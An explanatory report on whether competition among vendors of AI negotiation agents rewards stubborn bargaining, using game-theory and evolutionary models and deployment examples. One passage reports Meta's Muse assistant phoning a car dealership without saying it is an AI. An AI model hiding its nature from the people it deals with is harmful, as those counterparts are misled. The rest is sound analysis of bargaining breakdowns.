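# Would competition between vendors favour stubborn negotiation agents?

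## What is a stubborn negotiation agent, and how could a market select for it?

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains over a price or other terms for a client, which may be a person or a company. The firm that supplies the agent is the vendor, and the human or software on the other side is the counterpart. Many agents change their demands during the talks, but a stubborn agent makes a demand and keeps to it whatever the counterpart does.

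Economists who treat bargaining as an evolutionary process have described conditions in which bargainers who never concede earn more than flexible ones. Clients who choose an agent by the money it brings in might therefore unintentionally fill the market with stubborn software. When two stubborn agents meet, their demands may be incompatible, and then a sale that both clients wanted falls through. Clients could end up worse off as a group even though each chose sensibly. People who never hire an agent could also be affected, since a shop that fails to agree terms with a supplier has less to sell.

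### Who uses negotiation agents in 2026

Large companies began with low-stakes purchases. Walmart was an early client of Pactum, a firm that sells automated negotiation with suppliers. In 2023 it negotiated this way only with suppliers of things like shopping carts and office supplies, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals*. By 2025 Walmart was using AI to settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, according to Revilla and Saenz's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025). Other firms delegate less. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement, and the telecoms company Vodafone has used a semi-autonomous system for maintenance and operations contracts, with people keeping the critical decisions. MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless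 negotiator* (2026) names the same three companies as using such agents to handle supplier deals at scale.

Pactum now claims more than 50 large clients, $55 billion of spending under management and typical cost reductions of 1 to 7%, though a vendor's figures about its own product deserve some skepticism. It also has rivals. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) lists Duvo.ai, Relex Solutions and Gain among the companies whose tools help retailers communicate and negotiate with suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that in China, Alibaba's Accio negotiates supplier prices and an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the marketplace Xianyu.

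Consumer services are newer and smaller. CarEdge charges $50 a month to bargain with American car dealers. Its founder says in KGTV's *AI car-buying service CarEdge helps shoppers save money, skip dealership pressure* that it has had about 2,500 users, who saved a little over $1,500 per purchase. Coalescent Labs (2026), which launched a competitor called CarDeal GPT in June 2026, instead takes 3% of whatever the buyer saves. General-purpose assistants haggle too. Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* describes an engineer who had ChatGPT chat with Verizon's customer service for a little over an hour. His internet bill fell from $94.99 to $69.99 a month.

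In most of these cases, the counterpart still seems to be a person, such as a supplier's sales manager, a car dealer or someone in a call centre. Negotiation between two software agents is the harder case for the theory and, at least for cars, is still mostly a forecast. *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (González, 2026) reports an industry figure's prediction that agent-to-agent buying will be standard by 2029, but adds that nobody knows whether buyers and dealers will adopt it.

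### Surplus, breakdown and the Nash demand game

In a used-car sale, the seller might prefer to keep the car rather than accept less than $8,000, and the buyer might prefer to walk away rather than pay more than $10,000. Each figure is a reservation value, the worst terms a party would really accept. The $2,000 between them is the surplus, the two sides' combined gain from a deal compared with no deal. At $9,000, each side gets half of the surplus. At $9,600, the seller gets $1,600 and the buyer gets $400, and both still do better than without a sale.

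If the talks end without a sale, the $2,000 is lost. This is a breakdown, a negotiation that ends without a deal although both sides could have gained from one. If the buyer's limit had been $7,500, ending without a sale would not have been a breakdown, because no deal could have benefited both sides. Outsiders can rarely tell the two cases apart. For example, Pactum said in 2023 that it had closed deals with 68% of the Walmart suppliers it approached, but that figure doesn't show whether the other 32% had nothing to gain, never engaged, or rejected terms that were too demanding.

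The simplest model of such a situation is the Nash demand game, which bears the name of the mathematician John Nash. Both sides name a share of the surplus at the same moment, without talking first. Call the seller's demand x and the buyer's y, as fractions of the pie:

- if x + y ≤ 1, the seller gets x and the buyer gets y;
- if x + y > 1, both get nothing.

Suppose the seller demands 60% of the $2,000, which means a price of $9,200. A buyer who demands 40% will accept that price. If the buyer demands 50% instead, the two demands add up to 110%. The buyer will then pay no more than $9,000, so there is no sale.

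Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100% is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own demand alone. Asking for more prevents a deal, and asking for less gives money away. This is as true of 60/40 and 90/10 as it is of 50/50. The rules don't determine which of these splits the two sides reach, so stubbornness can influence the outcome. If the seller will certainly hold out for 60%, the buyer's best reply is to demand 40%, however unfair the buyer finds it.

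The game leaves out the rounds, pauses and bluffs of real haggling. A demand in it is best interpreted as the point at which a side stops making concessions.

### What counts as stubborn

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997), the economist Tore Ellingsen calls agents "obstinate" if their demands do not depend on the opponent, and "sophisticated" if they adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. This report calls them stubborn and flexible, respectively. A flexible agent takes any deal that is better than none.

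A negotiation agent is stubborn if nothing its counterpart says or does will change its demand. It doesn't have to be greedy, since a program that always insists on exactly half is also stubborn. A supermarket price tag works the same way.

Much of what people call hard bargaining fails this test. An agent might open at $10,800 for the car, complain at length, and come down step by step to $9,100. Its aggressive opening makes it look stubborn, but its final price depended on how the buyer responded, so it is flexible.

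Capability is separate from stubbornness. It is skill at reading the situation and finding good terms. Suppose the seller also has a set of winter tyres that would sell for $100 elsewhere but are worth $400 to this buyer. An agent that discovers this and adds the tyres to the sale raises the surplus from $2,000 to $2,300, and its client can gain without refusing anything. A capable agent may also claim a larger share of the surplus, for instance by working out that the buyer's limit is close to $10,000. High earnings are therefore poor evidence of stubbornness. When Liang and Xu had language models (the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors) bargain with one another, a model's capability determined how much surplus the two sides created, but the company that made the model was a better predictor of who captured it.

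Stubbornness is a matter of degree. An agent's toughness, written t, is the amount by which it acts as if its client's reservation value were better than it is. If the car seller's agent behaves as though the minimum were $8,600 instead of $8,000, then t is $600. This agent still bargains, but only between $8,600 and $10,000, and if it meets the buyer in the middle, the price is $9,300 rather than $9,000. If another buyer can pay at most $8,400, the agent walks away, and the two sides lose the $400 they could have shared. Economists use the term strategic delegation for choosing a representative whose aims differ from one's own, as a client does by knowingly hiring a tough agent because the other side will concede more to it.

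### How better results turn into more users

Vendors build different types of negotiation agents, and clients choose among them partly by looking at what each has earned for others. The agents then negotiate in pairs that no single client controls, and the results influence the next round of choices. Agents that earn more for their clients gain users from those that earn less. This process, called selection, can produce a market of stubborn agents even if nobody wants one.

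Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal behaviour and economists later took over, has a standard formula for this, the replicator rule. A type's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff minus the average payoff:

change in share = share × (payoff of the type − average payoff)

The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) also divides by the average payoff, so the result is a fraction that doesn't depend on the currency.

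To illustrate the rule, suppose there are many car sales like the one above and only two types of agent. The stubborn type always demands 60% of the surplus. The flexible type accepts the remaining 40% when it recognises a stubborn agent, and splits the surplus evenly with another flexible agent.

| | Against a stubborn agent | Against a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| A stubborn agent earns | $0 | $1,200 |
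| A flexible agent earns | $800 | $1,000 |

If one agent in ten is stubborn and agents meet at random, stubborn agents earn $1,080 on average, because nine in ten of their counterparts give way. Flexible agents earn $980, and the average across all agents is $990. Stubborn agents therefore earn $90 more than average, and their share rises from 10% to about 10.9% after one round.

If half the agents in the market are stubborn, half of a stubborn agent's negotiations break down. Its average earnings drop to $600, while flexible agents make $900, so it loses users even though its program and its demand haven't changed. In this example, the two types earn the same amount, $960, when 20% of agents are stubborn, and the share settles there. An agent's earnings depend on which other agents are in the market, so a good record this year may not carry over to the next.

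The replicator rule describes imitation as well as biological reproduction, so it can apply to a market in software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that the rule follows if each person picks someone else at random, compares their latest payoffs, and, if that person did better, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. A car buyer who asks a colleague how much her agent saved her, and switches to that agent if the gap is large, is behaving roughly like this.

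Imitators can switch to a type that did well only because of the current mix of types, and its advantage then disappears as more of them adopt it. In the table, this happens to the stubborn type once its share passes one in five. Imitators also cannot copy an agent that nobody uses, because it has no results for them to see, so under pure imitation its share stays at zero. In a real market, vendors can introduce such an agent, because they can work out what would sell and then build it. The Brown–Nash–von Neumann dynamic is closer to this. Under it, people move to any option that would beat the current average, including options that nobody has tried, but they have to know every possible strategy and what each would earn.

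### What the counterpart knows, and what a breakdown costs

The example quietly settled two matters in favour of the stubborn agent, and whether competition favours stubbornness turns on both.

One is observability, p, which is the probability that the counterpart knows what kind of agent it faces before it commits itself. The table assumes that p is 1. A flexible agent accepts 40% because it knows that the other side will not move. Without that knowledge, it would demand its usual half, the two demands would add up to 110%, and both clients would get nothing. If flexible agents recognise a stubborn agent only half the time, the stubborn agent earns an average of $600 against them instead of $1,200. That is less than the $1,000 a flexible agent earns against another flexible agent.

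The other side does not always know that it is dealing with an agent. Pactum says that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart campaign on payment terms preferred negotiating with its software to negotiating with a human, so these suppliers evidently knew that they faced a machine, though not necessarily how much it would concede. Phone calls reveal less. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* describes Muse, Meta's personal assistant, calling a Volvo dealership for its user without explicitly identifying itself as an AI. By contrast, CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports an October 2026 plan to let Walmart shoppers authorise individual agents by name. Those agents will shop rather than negotiate, but a similar system could in principle let a seller look up an agent's record before making an offer. A seller who can identify agents can also exclude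 them. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports that Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have all barred agents from carrying out transactions for consumers.

The disagreement cost, c, is what each side loses in a breakdown beyond its share of the surplus, such as fees, delay or a damaged relationship. The table sets it at zero, so two stubborn agents only waste each other's time. A value near zero is plausible for a buyer with a similar car waiting at the next dealer, or for the Verizon customer, who already had an offer of faster service from Comcast at $50. It is much less plausible for a retailer that loses the only supplier of a part it needs by Monday.

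Animal fights involve the same trade-off. In the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973, two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or the other backs down, and a Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, one of them is injured and loses C. As long as C is larger than V, the stable share of Hawks is V/C. If C is twice V, half the population are Hawks, and if C is four times V, a quarter are. More harmful fights therefore make Hawks rarer but do not eliminate them. The formula assumes that a Dove notices an attack in time to escape unhurt. A Dove that noticed too late would share in the harm from the fight, and the Hawk would have one fewer easy win.

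## Why can refusing to concede pay?

Someone has to make the last concession in a negotiation, and people make it when they believe the other side won't. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this observation. A bargainer who visibly cannot give way can profit from it, because the counterpart has to choose between a poor deal and no deal, and will usually take the poor deal.

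The main example in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows how much the buyer values the house, the seller won't believe a promise never to go above $16,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. The buyer has given himself a toughness, t, of $4,000 by changing his own incentives rather than by bluffing.

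The trick works only if the seller can see the bet and nobody can undo it. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, it just removes the buyer's freedom to agree to $17,000. Even if the seller does know, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The third party would gain nothing from a sale at $16,000, so it might well accept.

Schelling saw that hiring an agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. A client can give an agent instructions that the other side can see are hard to change, or hand the matter to someone with different incentives. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling also mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had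 the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Software follows fixed instructions easily, but that alone doesn't satisfy Schelling's conditions. A supplier usually can't inspect the program and may be able to appeal to a person who can overrule it. Vodafone's staff, for example, still make the critical decisions. When an appeal is possible, the supplier can treat the software's refusal as an opening position.

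### When both sides try to commit

Schelling also imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first offer with these words wins, since the other side can only take it or leave it. If the two sides bargain by letter, though, each may sign a binding demand before the other's letter arrives. There is then no sale, because the demands are incompatible and neither side can retreat.

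*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models this danger formally. Both sides announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then stands firm or accepts the other's terms, and if both stand firm, they get no deal.

In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) describes Crawford's result that if a high cost of backing down is *unlikely*, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

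In a simplified model, two sides divide a pie of 1. Each side either asks for half or tries to commit to demanding two thirds, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one side's commitment holds, that side gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. If neither side's does, they split the pie evenly. If both do, they get nothing.

If q is 1/5, an attempt to commit earns 0.53 on average against someone who asks for half, while asking for half earns 0.50. Against someone who also tries to commit, an attempt earns 0.48, while asking for half earns 0.47. Trying to commit is therefore better whatever the other side does, so both sides try, and 4% of their negotiations break down. Each would earn 0.50 if neither tried, but either would earn less by stopping alone.

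If q is 1/2, two attempts are much more likely to collide. A side that expects the other to try for two thirds now earns 0.42 by asking for half and 0.38 by also trying for two thirds, so it can make sense to give way. An equilibrium without breakdowns then exists, although it favours one side. In this example, the change comes at q = 1/3. Below that, commitments are so unreliable that attempting one carries little risk, so both sides do. An agent that its client can overrule is an unreliable commitment of this kind, so human oversight would not necessarily remove the deadlocks.

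Two sides may still reach agreement when both can commit. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a later formal version of Schelling's theory, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. Some experimental evidence also suggests that commitment need not cause deadlock. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) compared bargaining in which people could credibly commit to rejecting proposals with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Players of the ultimatum game wasted a significant part of the gains even in late rounds. When commitment was allowed, late rounds were almost 100% efficient, including when both sides could commit. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the pattern, but there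 is no obvious reason for a program to have either unless someone builds them in.

### Ellingsen's model

Schelling's buyer chooses his commitment deliberately. Ellingsen asked instead which types of bargainer would spread if people copied whichever type had earned the most. His model is the closest of the three to a market where clients pick agents by their results.

Stubborn and flexible agents meet in random pairs to divide a pie. A stubborn agent's demand can be any share from nothing to everything. The details matter here, and Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) restate them in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*:

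- Two stubborn agents reach a deal only if their demands fit within the pie.
- A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one takes whatever the stubborn agent leaves.
- Two flexible agents get half each.

The model assumes that agents correctly identify each other's strategy once they have met, so observability (p in the previous section) is 1. Dawid and Dermietzel point out that Ellingsen refers to truthful communication but does not explain how it works. Correct identification is a lot to assume of two rival programs, and a 2003 model by the economist Anders Poulsen shows what can happen without it.

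Ellingsen found that when everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours stubborn agents who insist on at least half, and the only stable outcome is an equal split. When the amount is uncertain enough, flexible agents survive alongside greedy stubborn ones, and some negotiations end in conflict. The first result looks wrong in a market with only two types of agent, so that market is a useful place to start.

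### A market with two types

The earlier car example, in which stubborn agents demanded 60%, was a market of this kind. Let them now demand 2/3 of a pie of 1, with breakdowns again costing nothing beyond the lost pie. If s is the share of stubborn agents, average earnings are:

stubborn: 2/3 × (1 − s)

flexible: 1/2 × (1 − s) + 1/3 × s

As in the car example, stubborn agents gain users while they are rare and lose them once they are common. The two types earn the same average, 4/9, when the stubborn share s is 1/3. Both agents are then stubborn in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of meetings, and those meetings break down.

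If every agent were flexible, each client would earn 1/2. Competition has made all clients poorer than that, including those with stubborn agents, but none can do better by switching.

The same calculation works for any demand d above one half. The stable share of stubborn agents is 2d − 1, the share of meetings that break down is (2d − 1)², and average earnings are 2d(1 − d).

| Stubborn agent's demand | Share of agents that are stubborn | Meetings that break down | Average earnings |
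|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.67 | 33% | 11% | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 0.02 |

Nothing in this market stops demands from rising. When a third of agents demand 2/3 and the rest are flexible, a newcomer that demands 0.9 gets it from the two thirds that are flexible. It averages 0.6, while everyone else earns 0.44. A vendor could therefore beat the existing stubborn product with a greedier one, and a third vendor could then beat that product in the same way. If flexible and greedy agents were the only possible types, selection by results would destroy nearly all the gains from trade.

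### Agents that insist on half

Ellingsen's model also allows stubborn agents that demand exactly half. They reach agreement with flexible agents and with each other, and get half each time. They never reach agreement with greedy agents.

Suppose the greedy type demands almost the whole pie, so that a flexible agent gets practically nothing from it. Write G, F and H for the shares of greedy agents, flexible agents and half-demanders. Rounding "almost the whole pie" up to 1, average earnings are:

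greedy: F

flexible: (F + H) / 2

half-demander: (F + H) / 2

Greedy agents out-earn the others only if flexible agents (F) outnumber half-demanders (H), because greedy agents earn F and the others earn (F + H) / 2. The greedy type grows in that case and shrinks when half-demanders are more common. For example, with 10% greedy agents, 60% flexible agents and 30% half-demanders, greedy agents earn 0.60 and everyone else earns 0.45. With 40% flexible agents and 50% half-demanders instead, the others still earn 0.45, but greedy agents earn only 0.40 and lose users.

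Greedy agents that demand less are easier to keep out. An agent that demands 2/3 can enter a market of flexible agents and half-demanders only if fewer than a quarter are half-demanders. To keep out every possible demand, including one for nearly everything, half-demanders have to make up more than half of the market. Dawid and Dermietzel report the same condition from Ellingsen's analysis. The neutrally stable mixes are exactly those of half-demanders and flexible agents in which half-demanders are the majority. Neutrally stable means that a few newcomers of another type can at most match what the existing agents earn.

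Half-demanders can also rescue a market that has already collapsed. If everyone demands the entire pie, everyone earns zero. A few half-demanders in such a market make deals whenever they meet one another, so they earn more than zero and start to spread. A few flexible agents don't help, because they mostly meet greedy agents and give them the whole pie.

"Stubbornness pays" is therefore ambiguous. In a 1995 version of his paper, Ellingsen described the successful strategy as accepting any share of at least half and refusing anything smaller. A negotiator who does this refuses to be exploited, but every deal can still go through. Demanding 90% is also stubborn, but it works only while plenty of counterparts will accept 10%.

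Other models also arrive at the equal split. In Khan's *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* (2018), people respond to a sample of past demands using some rule of behaviour. The only neutrally stable state is one in which everybody demands half.

### Why the equal split can collapse

Relying on half-demanders is a problem because, in Ellingsen's model, a client never earns more with a half-demander than with a flexible agent. The two do equally well against flexible agents and half-demanders. Against a greedy agent, the flexible agent gets what is left, while the half-demander gets nothing. Against an agent that asks for only 20%, the flexible agent takes 80%, while the half-demander still asks for half.

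A half-demander's refusals mainly benefit other clients, because they make greed unprofitable. Economists would call this a public good, which markets tend to undersupply. When there are no greedy agents, half-demanders earn the same as the other non-greedy type, so clients have no reason to prefer them, and their share of agents can drift below one half by chance.

Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents bargaining in random pairs for 50,000 rounds. From time to time, each agent copied the strategy of a successful one, with a 1% chance of picking a strategy at random instead. When only stubborn strategies were available, the population quickly settled on demanding half and stayed there. Adding the flexible strategy made the equal split less secure.

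In one typical run, the equal split lasted until about round 25,000. Flexible agents had gradually replaced half-demanders, without visibly changing the deals. Then a random change produced a few agents that demanded everything. They did extremely well against the flexible majority, spread quickly, and wiped out both other types. With no flexible agents left to exploit, they earned almost nothing. The equal split took nearly 10,000 rounds to return.

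How widely the agents could compare results also mattered. In one set-up, where all agents updated together every 50 rounds, they earned an average of 0.30 out of a possible 0.50 when they copied the best of five others, and 0.46 when they could copy the best of the whole population. With the wider comparison, collapses still happened, but the population recovered from them much faster. The size of this effect depended a good deal on how often agents updated and whether they did so together, so these numbers are not a reliable guide to a real market. It is more believable that, in general, a long record of fair deals can hide a market's loss of protection against greed.

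### When the size of the pie varies

Ellingsen's other result applies when the size of the pie is uncertain, as it normally is in business. A buyer's agent may not know whether a supplier can lower its price a lot this month or hardly at all.

The following numbers are an illustration, not Ellingsen's. The pie is 0.6 or 1.4 with equal probability, so it still averages 1. Stubborn agents decide in advance how much to demand, whereas flexible agents can see the size of the pie. Nobody gets any part of the pie that two agents leave unclaimed.

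Agents with fixed demands now do badly against each other. Two agents that each demand 0.5 fail to agree whenever the pie is small, so they average 0.25. A flexible agent in the same market takes 0.1 from the small pie and 0.9 from the large one, for an average of 0.5. A stubborn agent could avoid these failures by demanding only 0.3, but a flexible agent would then average 0.7 against it. Flexible agents can enter and earn more whatever amount the stubborn agents demand.

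Once there are many flexible agents, greedy demands do well again. The best fixed demand against a mix of flexible and stubborn agents is 0.6, or very slightly less so that a flexible agent still gains something from a small pie. The market settles at half stubborn and half flexible agents, both types average 0.45, and one meeting in eight breaks down. No agent with a different fixed demand can enter and do better. This fits Ellingsen's explanation that flexibility attracts greediness. Flexible agents survive because they can adjust to the pie, and their presence sustains the greedy agents that cause the breakdowns.

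The example depends on stubborn agents being unable to measure the surplus. A program that could measure it could demand half of it regardless of how its counterpart behaved, so it would be stubborn and still adapt to a small surplus. Reservation values are usually private, however, so measuring the surplus would take considerable capability. In the used-car sale, an agent that insists on half has to work out that the buyer would pay $10,000 before it knows that half means a price of $9,000.

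Even with perfect information, two sides may disagree about what an even split is. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the economist Alvin Roth and his collaborators had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each person's tickets gave a chance of winning a personal prize, typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. Dividing the tickets evenly gives each person 50, while equalising their expected winnings gives 80 to the person with the $5 prize. Crawford's lecture slides, *Behavioural Economics* (2013), report that pairs who knew only their own prizes almost always agreed on 50/50. When both people knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize often asked for more than half the tickets and got them.

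In three such experiments, 8% to 33% of negotiations ended without agreement. This was especially common when both people knew enough to appeal to more than one idea of a fair split. Two agents that each demand half would have the same trouble if they defined half differently. If one insists on 50 tickets and the other on 80, they are as incompatible as two greedy agents, even though each is asking only for what it considers an equal share.

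## How tough an agent would selection produce?

A vendor's software might bargain, unlike Ellingsen's stubborn agents, and have a setting for how hard it pushes. This setting is its toughness, t. The car seller's agent with a minimum of $8,600 instead of $8,000 had a t of $600. If clients keep switching to whichever setting has earned the most, t could fall back to zero, rise until hardly any cars are sold, or settle somewhere in between.

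### Distorted aims, real payoffs

Economists study this kind of problem with the indirect evolutionary approach. In Ellingsen's model, selection works directly on demands. In the indirect approach, it works on what agents want or believe, and their demands follow from that:

1. Each agent has a fixed bias, such as treating the car as worth $600 more to its client than it is.
2. When two agents meet, each does as well as it can by its own biased standard, given how the other behaves.
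3. Clients count the result in real money, and the biases that bring in more of it spread.

Suppose the tough agent sells the car for $8,700. That is a gain of $100 by the agent's own standard but $700 for its client, and other clients hear about the $700.

A bias of this sort may survive competition even though it looks like a handicap. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profits, and an agent that turns down $8,400 for the car is failing to maximise its client's profit. But *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) lists models from 1992 onwards in which fairness, altruism, spite, envy or overconfidence survives selection by real payoffs. Biased individuals can do better in these models because other people treat them differently. Strategic delegation works the same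 way, except that the client hires a biased agent instead of being biased.

### An illustration with two tough agents

The following model is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Two agents bargain over a surplus S that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Their toughness is t1 and t2, so the surplus appears to them to be only S − t1 − t2. If this is negative, there is no deal. Otherwise the agents split the apparent surplus evenly, and side 1 also keeps the t1 that its agent had treated as a cost:

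side 1 gets t1 + (S − t1 − t2)/2 = (S + t1 − t2)/2

A deal happens with probability 1 − t1 − t2, and the average surplus in completed deals is (1 + t1 + t2)/2. Putting that average into the formula and multiplying by the probability of a deal gives side 1's average earnings:

earnings = (1 − t1 − t2) × (1 + 3t1 − t2) / 4

Two unbiased agents earn 1/4 each. If only side 1 is tough, it earns (1 − t1)(1 + 3t1)/4, which is (1 + 2t1 − 3t1²)/4. This is highest where 2 − 6t1 = 0, so the best toughness is 1/3. Side 1 then earns 1/3 instead of 1/4, although it loses every deal with a surplus below 1/3. Its unbiased counterpart earns 1/9 instead of 1/4.

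The counterpart's client has an obvious reason to switch to a tougher agent too. With both sides free to adjust, side 1's earnings are highest where 2 − 6t1 − 2t2 = 0, which gives:

best t1 = (1 − t2)/3

The same formula holds for side 2, so each side is making its best reply to the other when t1 = t2 = 1/4. A deal then needs a surplus of at least 1/2, so half of the worthwhile deals fail. Each side earns (1/2 × 3/2)/4 = 3/16, a quarter less than if neither had been tough. The share of earnings lost is smaller than the share of deals lost because the failed deals are the ones with the least to gain.

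Selection can reach a toughness of 1/4 without anyone calculating it. Suppose vendors sell every setting from 0 to 1/2. Because no opponent's toughness is below 0, users never gain by going above 1/3, and agents tougher than that lose users. Once those agents are gone, users never gain by going below 2/9, so agents softer than that disappear too. The upper limit then falls to 7/27, and the range keeps narrowing towards 1/4. Heifetz and colleagues prove that when this kind of elimination leaves a single value, the population converges to it under any process that favours higher payoffs, as long as every possible value is present at the start.

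In the market with two types, a greedier stubborn product could always beat the existing one, because flexible agents accepted whatever was left. Here, t stops rising because the surplus varies and a tough agent insists on a fixed amount of it, so extra toughness loses sales even when the counterpart is unbiased.

### Why every client toughens and every client loses

To put the illustration into money, let the surplus in a car sale be anywhere from $0 to $4,000, so that it averages $2,000 as in the earlier example. A toughness of 1/4 is then $1,000. Average earnings per negotiation, including the failed ones, are:

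| | Against an unbiased agent | Against an agent with t = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An unbiased agent earns | $1,000 | $563 |
| An agent with t = $1,000 earns | $1,313 | $750 |

The choice of agent is a prisoner's dilemma. The tough agent earns more whichever agent the counterpart uses, but when both clients choose it, each gets $750 instead of the $1,000 they would get if neither did.

In the earlier market, flexible agents survived because two stubborn agents earned nothing from each other. But two tough agents still make a deal when the surplus is large, so an unbiased agent never does better than a tough one, however common tough agents become.

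Extra toughness can hurt the other side's client without hurting the agent's own. When both agents have a toughness of $1,000, they make a deal in half of their negotiations. If one of them adds another dollar of toughness, its client gets 50 cents more in each of those deals, or 25 cents per negotiation on average. The agent also loses the occasional sale with a surplus of almost exactly $2,000, which costs its client 25 cents per negotiation on average. The gain and loss cancel out, so the client has no reason to want a tougher or softer agent. The other client, however, loses 50 cents per negotiation on average, 25 cents to the tougher side and 25 cents from the missed sales, and the tougher side doesn't have to compensate for that loss.

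Both clients would benefit if they agreed to make their agents a dollar less tough. But neither wants to do so alone, and they may never have heard of each other before their agents meet.

This all depends on the counterpart seeing the toughness. The split formula assumes the agents meet in the middle of the *apparent* surplus, so the buyer's agent must treat the seller's inflated minimum as the real one.

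### Heifetz and Segev's model

In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (2004), the economists Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev found that moderate toughness survives in a more general model. In experiments, people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it (the endowment effect), and negotiators tend to judge their own side's case too favourably. Heifetz and Segev asked whether such biases could survive because they make people tougher bargainers. *Learning to like what you have* (Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler, 2005) reaches a similar result for the endowment effect alone. The effect improves a trader's bargaining position, and some of it survives in the long run.

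Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, give a version of the model that is easy to calculate with. A seller values an item at s and a buyer values it at b. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. The seller acts as if her value were s + t1, and the buyer acts as if his were b − t2, so t1 and t2 measure how tough they are. Each side knows the other's toughness. For example, the buyer can't tell whether the seller values the item at 0.3 or 0.5, but he knows that she adds 0.1 to her value.

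The bargaining itself can follow many different procedures. The model needs only three averages from a procedure, all measured without any bias:

- P is the probability of a trade.
- U is the seller's average gain per negotiation, counting failed ones as zero.
- G is the two sides' combined average gain per negotiation.

Toughness shrinks the range of values in which trade is possible from 1 to 1 − t1 − t2, and the model assumes that the same procedure then operates on the smaller range. The seller's real earnings become:

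U × (1 − t1 − t2)³ + P × (1 − t1 − t2)² × t1

The first part is what the biased seller thinks she has gained. The second part adds back t1 for every completed trade, because the item was never worth that much extra to her. The buyer's earnings have the same form. When each side's toughness is the best reply to the other's, the seller's is:

t1 = (P − 3U) / (P + 3(P − G))

This result holds when each side's average gain per completed trade is less than a third of the range of values (for the seller, U/P < 1/3). If the seller starts with no bias, a little toughness raises her take in every completed trade, which gains her an amount proportional to P. It also shrinks the gains she was already making, which loses her an amount proportional to 3U. If the procedure completes only very lucrative trades, she loses too much from each missed trade for toughness to be worthwhile. A wide range of procedures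 meets the condition, and under them selection leads to this level of toughness from many different starting populations.

For example, Heifetz and colleagues use a sealed-bid procedure in which both sides write down a price and trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Even without any toughness, each side shades its price to get a better deal, so they trade only if the buyer values the item at least 0.25 more than the seller does. With P = 9/32 and G = 9/64, the formula gives a toughness of 1/10 on each side, which raises the required gap in values to 0.4. The probability of trade falls from 28% to 18%, and the combined gains fall from 0.141 to 0.108, a 23% drop.

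The reward for being the only tough bargainer is much smaller than this loss. By the same formula, a seller facing an unbiased buyer does best with a toughness of 1/9, and earns only about 5% more than she would with none. Even this small advantage is enough to start the process, because selection favours whatever earns more.

### Better procedures attract more toughness

The formula also has a consequence for vendors who want their agents to close more deals. Suppose a procedure completes a trade whenever the apparent gap between the two values is at least a fraction k of the apparent range, and splits the gain evenly. The sealed-bid procedure has k = 0.25. The other two rows show the formula's results for made-up procedures.

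| Gap needed for a trade (k) | Worthwhile trades completed without toughness | Toughness of each side after selection | Worthwhile trades completed after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.17 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.10 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0 | 25% |

The procedure in the top row finds every worthwhile trade, which in practice would require the agents to know each other's apparent limits. Without toughness, it completes four times as many trades as the procedure in the bottom row, but after selection it completes fewer than twice as many. It is still the best of the three, but its reliability lets agents be tough with little loss, because they can count on closing their remaining deals.

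Paying people to agree has a similar side effect. Heifetz and colleagues consider a subsidy paid to both traders whenever they complete a sale. If toughness were fixed, paying each trader 1/6 would be enough to make every worthwhile trade happen. But the agents bargain over the subsidy too, so there is more to gain from being tough. Toughness rises from 1/10 to 1/6, and the payment has to double to 1/3 to have the same effect. The policy still increases the gains from trade, but someone has to fund the payments.

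### Why a small bias nearly always pays

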